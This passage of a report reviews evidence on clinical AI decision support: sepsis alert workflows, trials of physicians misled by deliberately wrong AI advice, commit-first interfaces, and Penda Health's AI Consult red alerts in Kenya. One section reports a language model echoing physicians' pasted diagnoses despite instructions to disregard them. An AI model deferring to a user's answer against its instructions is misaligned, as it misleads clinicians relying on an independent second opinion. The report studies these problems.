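If a nurse spends 15 minutes reading and phoning about each of Duke's roughly 21 flagged patients a day, screening takes more than five hours, and the Duke nurses had other duties across the hospital. Sendak and colleagues also put staff time for the whole project at about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. That total includes building the software, so it overstates the time the nurse's role takes, but it leaves out the hours worked by the many students and trainees who helped.

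The extra step also causes delay. Some nurses at Duke felt uneasy about phoning with little information and waited for more results to appear in the record. One told Sandhu and colleagues that when a physician was busy with a resuscitation, it could take an hour or two to get through, which is up to two-thirds of the three hours allowed for the first treatment steps. A pop-up arrives at once, but the physicians said they were more likely to ignore pop-ups than calls. However, one also described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow."

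A harder problem to measure is uncertainty about who is responsible when the nurse and the physician disagree. One nurse said that if physicians weren't worried about sepsis, "I don't disagree with them." Deferring is reasonable for a nurse who is looking at a screen and has not seen the patient. But another nurse said it would be hard to press a physician she had no relationship with to start antibiotics, so a nurse with a well-founded worry may have no one else to raise it with. A hospital could name a third person in advance for nurses to call in these cases.

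Adding a person can also make others less watchful. This may have happened at UCSF, where each approval of the antibiotic order reassured the next person in line. A physician used to the calls might similarly be reassured when none comes. One emergency physician at Duke recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

Hospitals can get some of the benefit of role clarity without new staff. UC Davis could have added a line to its sepsis alert saying that the blood draw was a recommendation and that a nurse who disagreed should phone the physician. That would have made clear to Beebe what she was allowed to do, though not whether her patient had sepsis.

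### Separating the role from the model

None of these evaluations isolates the effect of naming someone to answer the alert. Kaiser's comparison hospitals had neither the alerts nor the remote nurses, so the lower mortality can be attributed only to the program as a whole. When Duke replaced its pop-ups, it changed the model, the threshold, the screen and the nurse's job at the same time. TREWS had no screening nurse, so its evaluation could not measure the effect of having one.

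Recent work has added more evidence about models than about who responds to their alerts. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the Duke model on 205,005 emergency encounters at four sites of another health system, Summa Health. The model ranked patients very well, with an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960. This suggests that the model can work at other hospitals, but the study did not test whether Duke's arrangement of nurses and phone calls would also work there.

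*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies measured what happened to care or patients after the alerts began. One was a randomized trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. Random assignment makes it much more likely that the alerts caused the improvement. But the trial only compared alerts with usual care, so it doesn't show who in a hospital should receive them.

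*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review from October 2026, includes a Canadian evaluation of CHARTwatch, another system that warns of deterioration. Nurses used its risk information to monitor patients and decide who would care for whom. The researchers compared 13,649 general medicine admissions with 8,470 admissions to units without the alerts, which helps to separate the program's effect from hospital-wide changes. But CHARTwatch also came with a set pathway for high-risk patients, so the effect of the alerts again cannot be separated from the effect of the response. Weaker reports have the same problem. For example, Infection Control Today (2026) describes an improvement in sepsis care at Goshen Health based on a before-and-after comparison of an entire process.

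The closest evidence on the nurse's contribution comes from *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), a before-and-after study of a different model in two emergency departments. In-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the departments introduced the model. Nurses reported telling the physician or other provider about their concern in about 55% of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. This fits the idea that alerts lead to treatment when nurses and providers talk about them. But the nurses chose which cases to pass on and may have chosen the clearest ones, which is the same problem as with prompt confirmation in TREWS.

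The October 2026 commentary attributes much of TREWS's advantage over the Epic model to the involvement of nurses and doctors in designing TREWS. It also acknowledges that the two systems differ in their training data, the definition of what they predict, where hospitals used them and how much support they had. A comparison of two products can't show which of these differences mattered most.

A direct test would keep the model and threshold the same and randomly assign wards to send alerts either straight to the treating clinician or to a nurse who screens them first. The researchers would need to measure deaths, time to treatment, and the hours that nurses and doctors spent on alerts. In a third group of wards, nurses could phone physicians about patients they had picked without the model's help, which would test Elish and Watkins's suspicion that much of the benefit comes from the call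 itself.

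## Physicians given wrong advice: what training changes

The systems at Duke, Kaiser Permanente and Johns Hopkins all rely on clinicians to recognize when the software is wrong. Hospitals usually prepare clinicians for this through training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians trained in AI handled wrong advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

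### The trial in Pakistan

The 44 physicians came from several medical institutions in Pakistan and had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to phrase requests to them and how to judge their answers critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. For every case, they could choose whether to look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional reference sources.

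The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive error-free recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, calls for subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. It does not list the errors, so readers can't judge from it how hard they were to spot. An earlier registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), explains the scoring. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. The graders did not know which group a physician was in.

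| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the cases contained none. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, wrong advice lowered the accuracy of the final diagnosis in the other three by about 29 percentage points, from roughly 90% to 62%. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which suggests a larger effect on those who read the wrong advice.

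The trial shows that physicians can still follow plausible but wrong advice after a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course made them less likely to do so, because every participant had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison.

The study also had no group working without AI. The comparison group had correct advice in the same three cases, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis on her own, and still missed it after reading the wrong advice, widens the gap even though the model did not mislead her.

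Written cases have further limits. Someone has already collected the relevant facts, and the physician can't examine the patient, ask another question or wait for a test result that contradicts the model. No patient is harmed if she is wrong, so she may check less carefully than she would at work. But she also has 12 uninterrupted minutes per case, which a busy clinic may not allow. The error rate was also artificial, since few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong half the time, and some participants may have become suspicious after noticing the first mistake.

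### Wrong ratings and experienced readers

Dratsch and colleagues had already shown in 2023 how strongly a wrong suggestion can affect radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the ratings and made some of them wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%.

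More experienced readers were less affected by wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced got more than half of those images wrong. There were only five readers in that group, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses and says that current evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

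The drop was an estimated 29 points in Pakistan and 60 points among inexperienced radiologists, but training may not explain the difference because the tasks had little in common. The radiologists had to choose between neighboring categories on a scale, with a suggested answer in front of them, whereas the physicians in Pakistan could ignore the chatbot and look things up.

Later experiments have found the same pattern with other images. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers judged 63% unremarkable when they worked alone but only 23% when they saw the mark. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed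 at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage represents only 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers may not hold in a larger group.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with trained pathology experts, also found that AI recommendations pulled their judgments toward the suggested answer, and that experience seemed to reduce this effect. The experts relied on the AI more when they were under time pressure or felt confident in their decisions. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that she has checked the output independently.

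The total harm can still be small if the tool is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings. The pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 of them (9.1%) and became less accurate in 32 (0.6%). Only 12 readings met the strict definition of adopting the AI's error. A hospital needs these totals to decide whether to buy the tool. To decide how to train its staff, it also needs to know how often they follow the AI when it is wrong, because that rate can be high even when the total is low.

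### Four kinds of training

The course in Pakistan taught general AI literacy: how language models work, how they fail and how to question them. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another randomized trial, all 60 physicians had trained in AI, so it too measures the value of access to a model rather than of the training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that physicians may benefit more from language models if they also receive AI-literacy training. That impression comes from comparing separate studies, which differed in much more than training.

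Hospitals also have trouble telling whether a course has worked. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) says in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that no validated test of these skills exists. The best-known questionnaire on digital health skills dates from 2006 and asks people to rate their own skills, which they tend to overestimate. A hospital legally required to demonstrate AI literacy can therefore record attendance much more easily than it can measure learning.

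Instruction in one tool's limits is narrower, covering which patients the tool suits, what its output means and which mistakes it tends to make. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen without it. A Dutch tool called INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. Users applied it when choosing the first treatment, and it produced inadequate recommendations. A general course on how AI makes mistakes might not have prevented this, because the users were mistaken about which patients the tool was for.

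Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts about what such instruction should contain. The clinicians wanted to know whose data the model was trained on, so they could compare those people with their own patient. They found the AUROC hard to use and asked for measures closer to a clinical decision. Both groups wanted specific warnings about misuse to be available in the software during use. The interviews don't show whether having this information would improve clinicians' decisions.

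A third approach is practice on outputs that the teacher knows to be wrong. Trainees work through realistic cases, accept or reject the advice, and then find out which advice was wrong. Users rarely find this out in routine work, which may be why familiarity with AI seems to protect them so little. Axis Imaging News reports on research in which previous use of AI readers did not reliably predict how a tool would affect a radiologist's performance. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot course, in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then did a hands-on exercise with a chatbot. Feedback during live work may also teach. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) suggests that it helped clinicians in Kenya learn to avoid common mistakes over time.

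Refresher training after an update addresses outdated knowledge. For example, a nurse who had learned the first version of Epic's sepsis model well could confidently misread the second version's scores. Similarly, a physician who has learned to distrust a language model's drug doses may keep checking those after an update, even if the new version makes most of its mistakes elsewhere.

None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to different kinds of training and then gave them wrong advice. Instruction in a tool's limits and practice on wrong outputs seem the most promising because they teach people to recognize particular errors, but that is a judgment based on how the errors arise, not a measured result. Testing whether training helps at all would have required only adding an untrained version of each group to the Pakistani trial, or about 44 more physicians.

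### Committing to an answer first

Designers can also change when clinicians see the advice. A commit-first interface requires clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the software's advice. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation first, and particularly when they saw its explanation first. An essay in TIME by evaluators of an AI tool for MRI scans recommends that radiologists read each scan carefully before using the tool as a second opinion.

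The best direct comparison supports commit-first interfaces less than this would suggest. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a language model's analysis either before or after they wrote their own. Physicians who had only conventional references scored 75% on average. The average was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a gap that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 7.6 points in favor of AI first to 1.7 points against). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

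Committing first also took longer (688 seconds per case compared with 631), but the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions increased the difference to 92 seconds, or about 15%. At that rate, a doctor who used the tool for 20 patients a day would need an extra half hour.

However, Everett and colleagues did not insert any errors into the advice. The model was usually right, and on its own it scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. The trial therefore measured mainly how much good advice physicians followed under each arrangement, whereas committing first is meant to keep them from following bad advice. An arrangement could easily lead physicians to follow less good advice and still protect them better from bad advice.

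The trial also showed that the AI can anchor on the physician. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model tended to agree with them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. Seeing the physician's answer makes the model much less useful as a second opinion, so software could send it only the case and add the physician's answer after it replies.

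In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer written questions alone. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

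In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases (65%), so committing to an answer first gave only partial protection. Those who thought that none of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought that at least one did. Physicians would learn to check sources in an AI course, but here a source that seemed to support the AI's answer made the error more convincing. The numbers are small, and the study had no AI-first group, so it doesn't show how many more right answers physicians would have abandoned without committing first.

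Other results are mixed. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared physicians who diagnosed before seeing the AI's suggestion with physicians who had its input while they reasoned. The second group did about as well, and in some cases better. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms, then reassessed them with AI output. When a resident's confidence changed but the rating did not, the main reason was that the resident trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. Committing to an answer first may therefore leave reviewers more confident in it without prompting them to look at the image again.

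*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint from Qazi's team, reports a gain from a different change to the interface. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which again contained deliberate errors in three. One group also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a colored traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

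Everyone had taken the training, so the gain came on top of any effect the training had. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other language models may spot such errors more easily than errors they would also make. If all the models share a mistaken belief about a disease, the traffic light could show green beside a wrong diagnosis.

Whatever the order, the interface should make it easy to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The task was not medical, but many clinical systems also let users accept advice with one click and make them fill in a form to reject it.

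### When the reviewer's own skill declines

Both training and commit-first interfaces assume that the clinician could reach the right answer without the AI. Regular use of AI may weaken that ability. In a 2025 Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after AI became part of their routine work. Sánchez reports that the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

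The doctors may have lost skill, but the study was observational and can't rule out other explanations. The patients examined in the later period may have had fewer adenomas. If doctors had more examinations to get through, they may have spent less time on each. The later examinations without AI may also have differed from those with it, for instance if doctors preferred to use AI on patients they expected to be difficult. And doctors used to on-screen markers might have been less alert without them, a habit they could perhaps correct quickly. Sánchez classifies such before-and-after comparisons as signals for further research.

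A doctor who lost some of her unaided skill would catch fewer of an AI system's errors. Suppose the system misses 10 of 100 growths. A doctor who finds 80% of growths unaided would catch eight of those ten if she searched as carefully as she would alone. If her unaided skill fell to 60%, she would catch six, and the number that both missed would double from two to four. In practice she would probably catch fewer, because the growths that AI misses are likely to be harder than average for people to find too.

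Knowing that AI makes mistakes does not fill this gap. In the aneurysm study, the AI marked harmless features, including an infundibulum, a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. A reader who can't tell an infundibulum from an aneurysm has no good reason to reject the mark, however skeptical she is of the software. She needs training in reading brain scans, which takes far longer than a 20-hour course on AI.

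A hospital could preserve these skills by having clinicians work without AI from time to time, but in colonoscopy this could harm patients. Sánchez cites a randomized trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the benefit is that large, some patients examined without AI will go home with growths that the doctor would have found with it. Doctors could instead practice on recorded examinations, which the hospital could also use to check whether their unaided detection was getting worse.

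## AI Consult in Kenya: red alerts before and after coaching

Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinicians a language model's advice during real visits and recorded what they did with it. Most of the experiments on wrong advice used written cases, in which no patient could be harmed. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reviews the patient's record at set points in the visit. If it finds a serious problem, it shows a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

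Most of these patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe independently, treating everything from infant fevers to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask. In 2019 and 2020, Penda built fixed decision rules for some common conditions into its electronic record. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, though Penda was making other improvements at the same time. But the rules covered few conditions, and Penda wanted a tool that could comment on any case.

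### A button that clinicians had to press

In the first version, launched in February 2024, the clinician clicked a button, chose a type of feedback and read the model's comments in a text box. Penda says clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In the system's logs, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*) found lower use for most of that year, rising from 4% to 47% over eight months and averaging 21.7%. Use was still climbing, so the 60% may describe the last months before Penda replaced this version.

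Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed staff about when they pressed the button. Some clinicians used it for complex or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. This is a sensible way to save time, but a clinician who is confidently wrong about a familiar-looking case has no reason to ask for help. The researchers therefore recommended a design that runs without a request. Clinicians also complained that the internet connection failed, and that the model sometimes suggested medicines not available in Kenya or tests their clinics rarely did.

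For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which the clinician had requested the most detailed feedback. Clinicians changed nothing in response in 62% of these visits. They acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice but 58% of the harmful advice.

The apparent preference for bad advice probably arose partly because following beneficial advice usually meant changing the plan. Harmful advice sometimes endorsed a mistake already in the notes, so a clinician could "follow" it by doing nothing. The researchers audited the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions of this sort and few were clear instances of the model proposing something dangerous. The figures may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to get a busy clinician to change course.

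### Green, yellow and red

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in the field for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines and moves to another field, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action.

In AI Consult, green means no concerns and appears as a checkmark. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge. The clinician can then continue without changing anything, so a red alert is weaker than a hard stop that blocks a prescription.

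Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a useful yellow alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert, which the tool's rules allowed her to leave unopened, prompted her to check his heart because it was beating too fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

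Penda sets the thresholds between the colors with written instructions that define each color for the language model and include sample cases, whereas a hospital using a sepsis model picks a numerical score. Penda uses one sample to teach the model to return red when vital signs are missing. Penda can change a threshold by rewriting a few sentences, but nobody can calculate in advance how many more alerts a new sentence will produce, so Penda has to try it out.

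### What testing changed

Penda first considered running the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or the pharmacy. In testing, this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the next steps to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take them back. Penda moved the check to when the clinician leaves a field, which usually comes before that conversation.

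The new timing introduced a fault that could cause repeated red alerts. If a clinician acknowledged a red alert about an earlier step while still writing her notes, the software treated her click as a sign that she had finished them. It sent the notes for review, and the model returned another red alert because they were incomplete. Acknowledging that alert could start the cycle again. Engineers changed the rules so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check, which ended the loop.

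Red alerts also appeared too often when parts of the patient's history were missing. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but recording them all would have required a drastic change in how Penda's clinicians wrote their notes. Penda relaxed the threshold for missing history but kept the red alert for missing vital signs, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis. After feedback from clinicians, Penda also stopped the model from recommending tests that its clinics couldn't do.

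The first design had only red alerts. Penda added yellow for problems worth raising that did not justify a pop-up. It added the green checkmark because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen were waiting in case an alert was coming.

The model's responses slowed down only after launch, when many clinicians were using the tool at once, and advice again arrived after the decision. Penda's staff discovered this by watching clinicians at work in every clinic. They rewrote the software until the average response took less than three seconds.

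### The "left in red" rate

To tell whether clinicians acted on red alerts, Penda used the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was red. If a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, gets a red alert and removes the drug, the model checks the record again and will probably return green or yellow. If she acknowledges the alert but keeps the prescription, the visit is left in red. A high rate can mean that clinicians never saw the alerts, saw them without reading them, or read them and disagreed.

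The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it would have been if clinicians had seen no alerts. Penda therefore gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic and ran it in shadow mode for the rest, so only the first group saw the model's responses.

At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Over the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts did only slightly better than colleagues who didn't, despite training beforehand. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found that most were high quality, so bad advice was not the main explanation.

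In March 2025, Penda began what it called active deployment. It appointed a respected clinician at each clinic as a "peer champion" to show colleagues how to use the tool and coach them every week. Clinical leaders presented real cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Clinicians also received their own left-in-red rates and their ranks among their peers, which surprised many of them. Some had been writing their notes after the patient left for the pharmacy, and coaches persuaded them to write during the visit, when the advice could still affect the patient's care.

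| | Clinicians who saw alerts | Clinicians in shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, at the start | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Visits left in red, after coaching | 20% | 40% |
| Visits that started red, at the start | 45% | 45–50% |
| Visits that started red, at the end | 35% | 45–50% |

A visit "started red" if the model's first response in any category was red. The share of visits that started red fell from 45% to 35%, which means clinicians were avoiding some problems before the model flagged them. They may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned what to write in the notes to avoid a red response. These explanations can overlap, since a clinician who starts recording vital signs every time is both practicing better and writing notes that are less likely to get a red response.

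Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour. Even at 35%, a clinician working at that pace would get a red alert in about two visits every hour. The rate fell from 20% to zero for clinicians near the top of the ranking, but those who left the most visits in red slipped back toward the end. Coaching and rankings may do little for people who have stopped paying attention to the tool.

The coaching's share of the improvement is unknown. During the first month, Penda was still revising the alerts and speeding up the software, and red alerts did not appear reliably. Some clinicians may have begun acting on alerts because they could finally see them in time or had grown more used to the tool. Penda assigned the tool at random but not the coaching, so the comparison with shadow mode measures their combined effect. Penda could have separated the two effects by giving every clinician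 the finished tool and coaching only half of the clinics.

Ranking clinicians by this rate is risky because it counts a justified refusal as a failure. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A clinician who wants a better rank may follow such an alert. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found a clinically meaningful diagnostic error in 46.2% of the visits left in red for diagnosis. They found no such error in the other visits, more than half of the total, so a rate of zero would be a poor target.

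The same reviews show that a green checkmark gives little reassurance. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the model's last response on the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of those where its last response on treatment was green. For the choice of tests, the color had almost no relation to errors, which occurred in about 30% of visits whether the response was red, yellow or green. A clinician who takes green as approval of the whole plan makes the same mistake as a doctor who assumes a patient doesn't have sepsis because no alert fired.

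### The 2025 study of clinical errors

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* evaluated the rollout across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics (its two groups total 39,579). Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 24.2) and 13% fewer treatment errors (6.8 to 18.3).

These are relative reductions. The study also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from roughly 57% to 49%. If the tool caused these reductions, it would prevent tens of thousands of errors a year at Penda. However, clinicians with the tool still made a treatment error in about half their visits.

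Physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 of the 39,849 visits for errors, and the main results use only the visits from March onward, after the coaching had begun. In the first month, diagnostic errors were 6% lower with the tool and treatment errors 4% lower, but both differences could have been due to chance. The larger effect from March onward fits the idea that coaching helped, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and the reduction in errors in choosing tests was slightly smaller from March onward than before.

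The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, which protects against favoritism. But they saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. A fuller note can make the same care look better, particularly in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study with one author from Nairobi County. OpenAI supplied the model, funded the research, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. This involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, and the study reports several results unflattering to the tool. Visits took longer with it, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Patients also reported no clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that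 could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the call.

### The 2026 trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested whether patients did better. The Gates Foundation funded it. Three of the researchers work for Penda, and two of those three hold stock options in the company, but most of the others work at universities and research institutes. OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis.

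Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, then counted treatment failures within 14 days. A treatment failure could be a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

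Before adjustment, treatment failed very slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). But the main result, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, points to a benefit.

The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, and a value below 1 means that failure was less likely with the tool. The raw numbers give an odds ratio of about 1.08. The adjusted figure takes into account which clinic and which clinical officer each patient saw. This can reverse the direction of the result, as in an invented example with two clinics:

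| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 44 of 1,400 (3.1%) | 32 of 1,400 (2.3%) |

Treatment fails less often with the tool at each clinic but more often overall, because most of the patients treated with the tool went to the clinic where failures are common. Something similar probably happened in the trial. The researchers randomly assigned clinical officers rather than patients, and the patients were spread very unevenly. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

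The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer comparison, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool might cut the odds of failure by almost half or raise them by 8%. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues put the effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and it was too small to detect much subtler effects. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average of all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

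News reports on the trial could leave readers with opposite impressions. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

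The trial may also have underestimated what the tool can do. It added no incentives to act on the alerts, so it did not test the tool with a new round of coaching. It began only four days after the earlier rollout ended, in a network with just over 100 clinical officers. Most of them had probably taken part in that rollout, and some of those working without the tool in the trial may already have used it for weeks. Any good habits they had kept would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

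Six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 visits and judged the diagnoses, treatment plans and documentation better when the officer had the tool. However, the researchers found no evidence of improvement in specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics or patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. Some of those comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a modest effect. But the tool also let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so a better-written plan does not always mean that the patient received different care.

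### A review of 1,000 red alerts

The same physicians examined 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. They rated it neutral in 40 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 (4.2%). The physicians then judged whether the clinical officer had followed the advice and whether that decision was justified.

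| | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the physicians considered 71.6% of all the officers' decisions unjustified. In 487 of these 716 decisions, the officer had followed part of the advice rather than ignoring the red alert.

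The article does not define partial adherence. The category might include both an officer who gave a child oxygen but did not arrange a referral and one who only added a missing temperature to the notes, though only the first would have dealt with much of the danger. If most of the partial cases resemble the first, the 71.6% figure makes the officers look much worse than they were. The most reliable figure is the 214 cases (21.4%) in which they rejected the advice outright without good reason.

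Even that figure depends on what the officers wrote down. A patient may have refused a test or been unable to pay for it, or the pharmacy may have run out of the recommended drug. The physicians could take these reasons into account only if the officers had recorded them.

Still, this review separates justified refusals from unjustified ones, which most figures on overridden drug alerts can't do. Officers did not follow 232 alerts at all, and the physicians thought only 18 of those refusals (8%) were justified. A hospital can't infer from this that its own staff are wrong to override alerts, because the advice in the trial was unusually good.

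The officers were only moderately good at recognizing bad advice. They rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe alerts outright (40%), compared with 22% of the safe ones. But they fully followed nine of the unsafe alerts (21%), about the same share as for safe alerts. With only 42 unsafe alerts, these percentages are rough.

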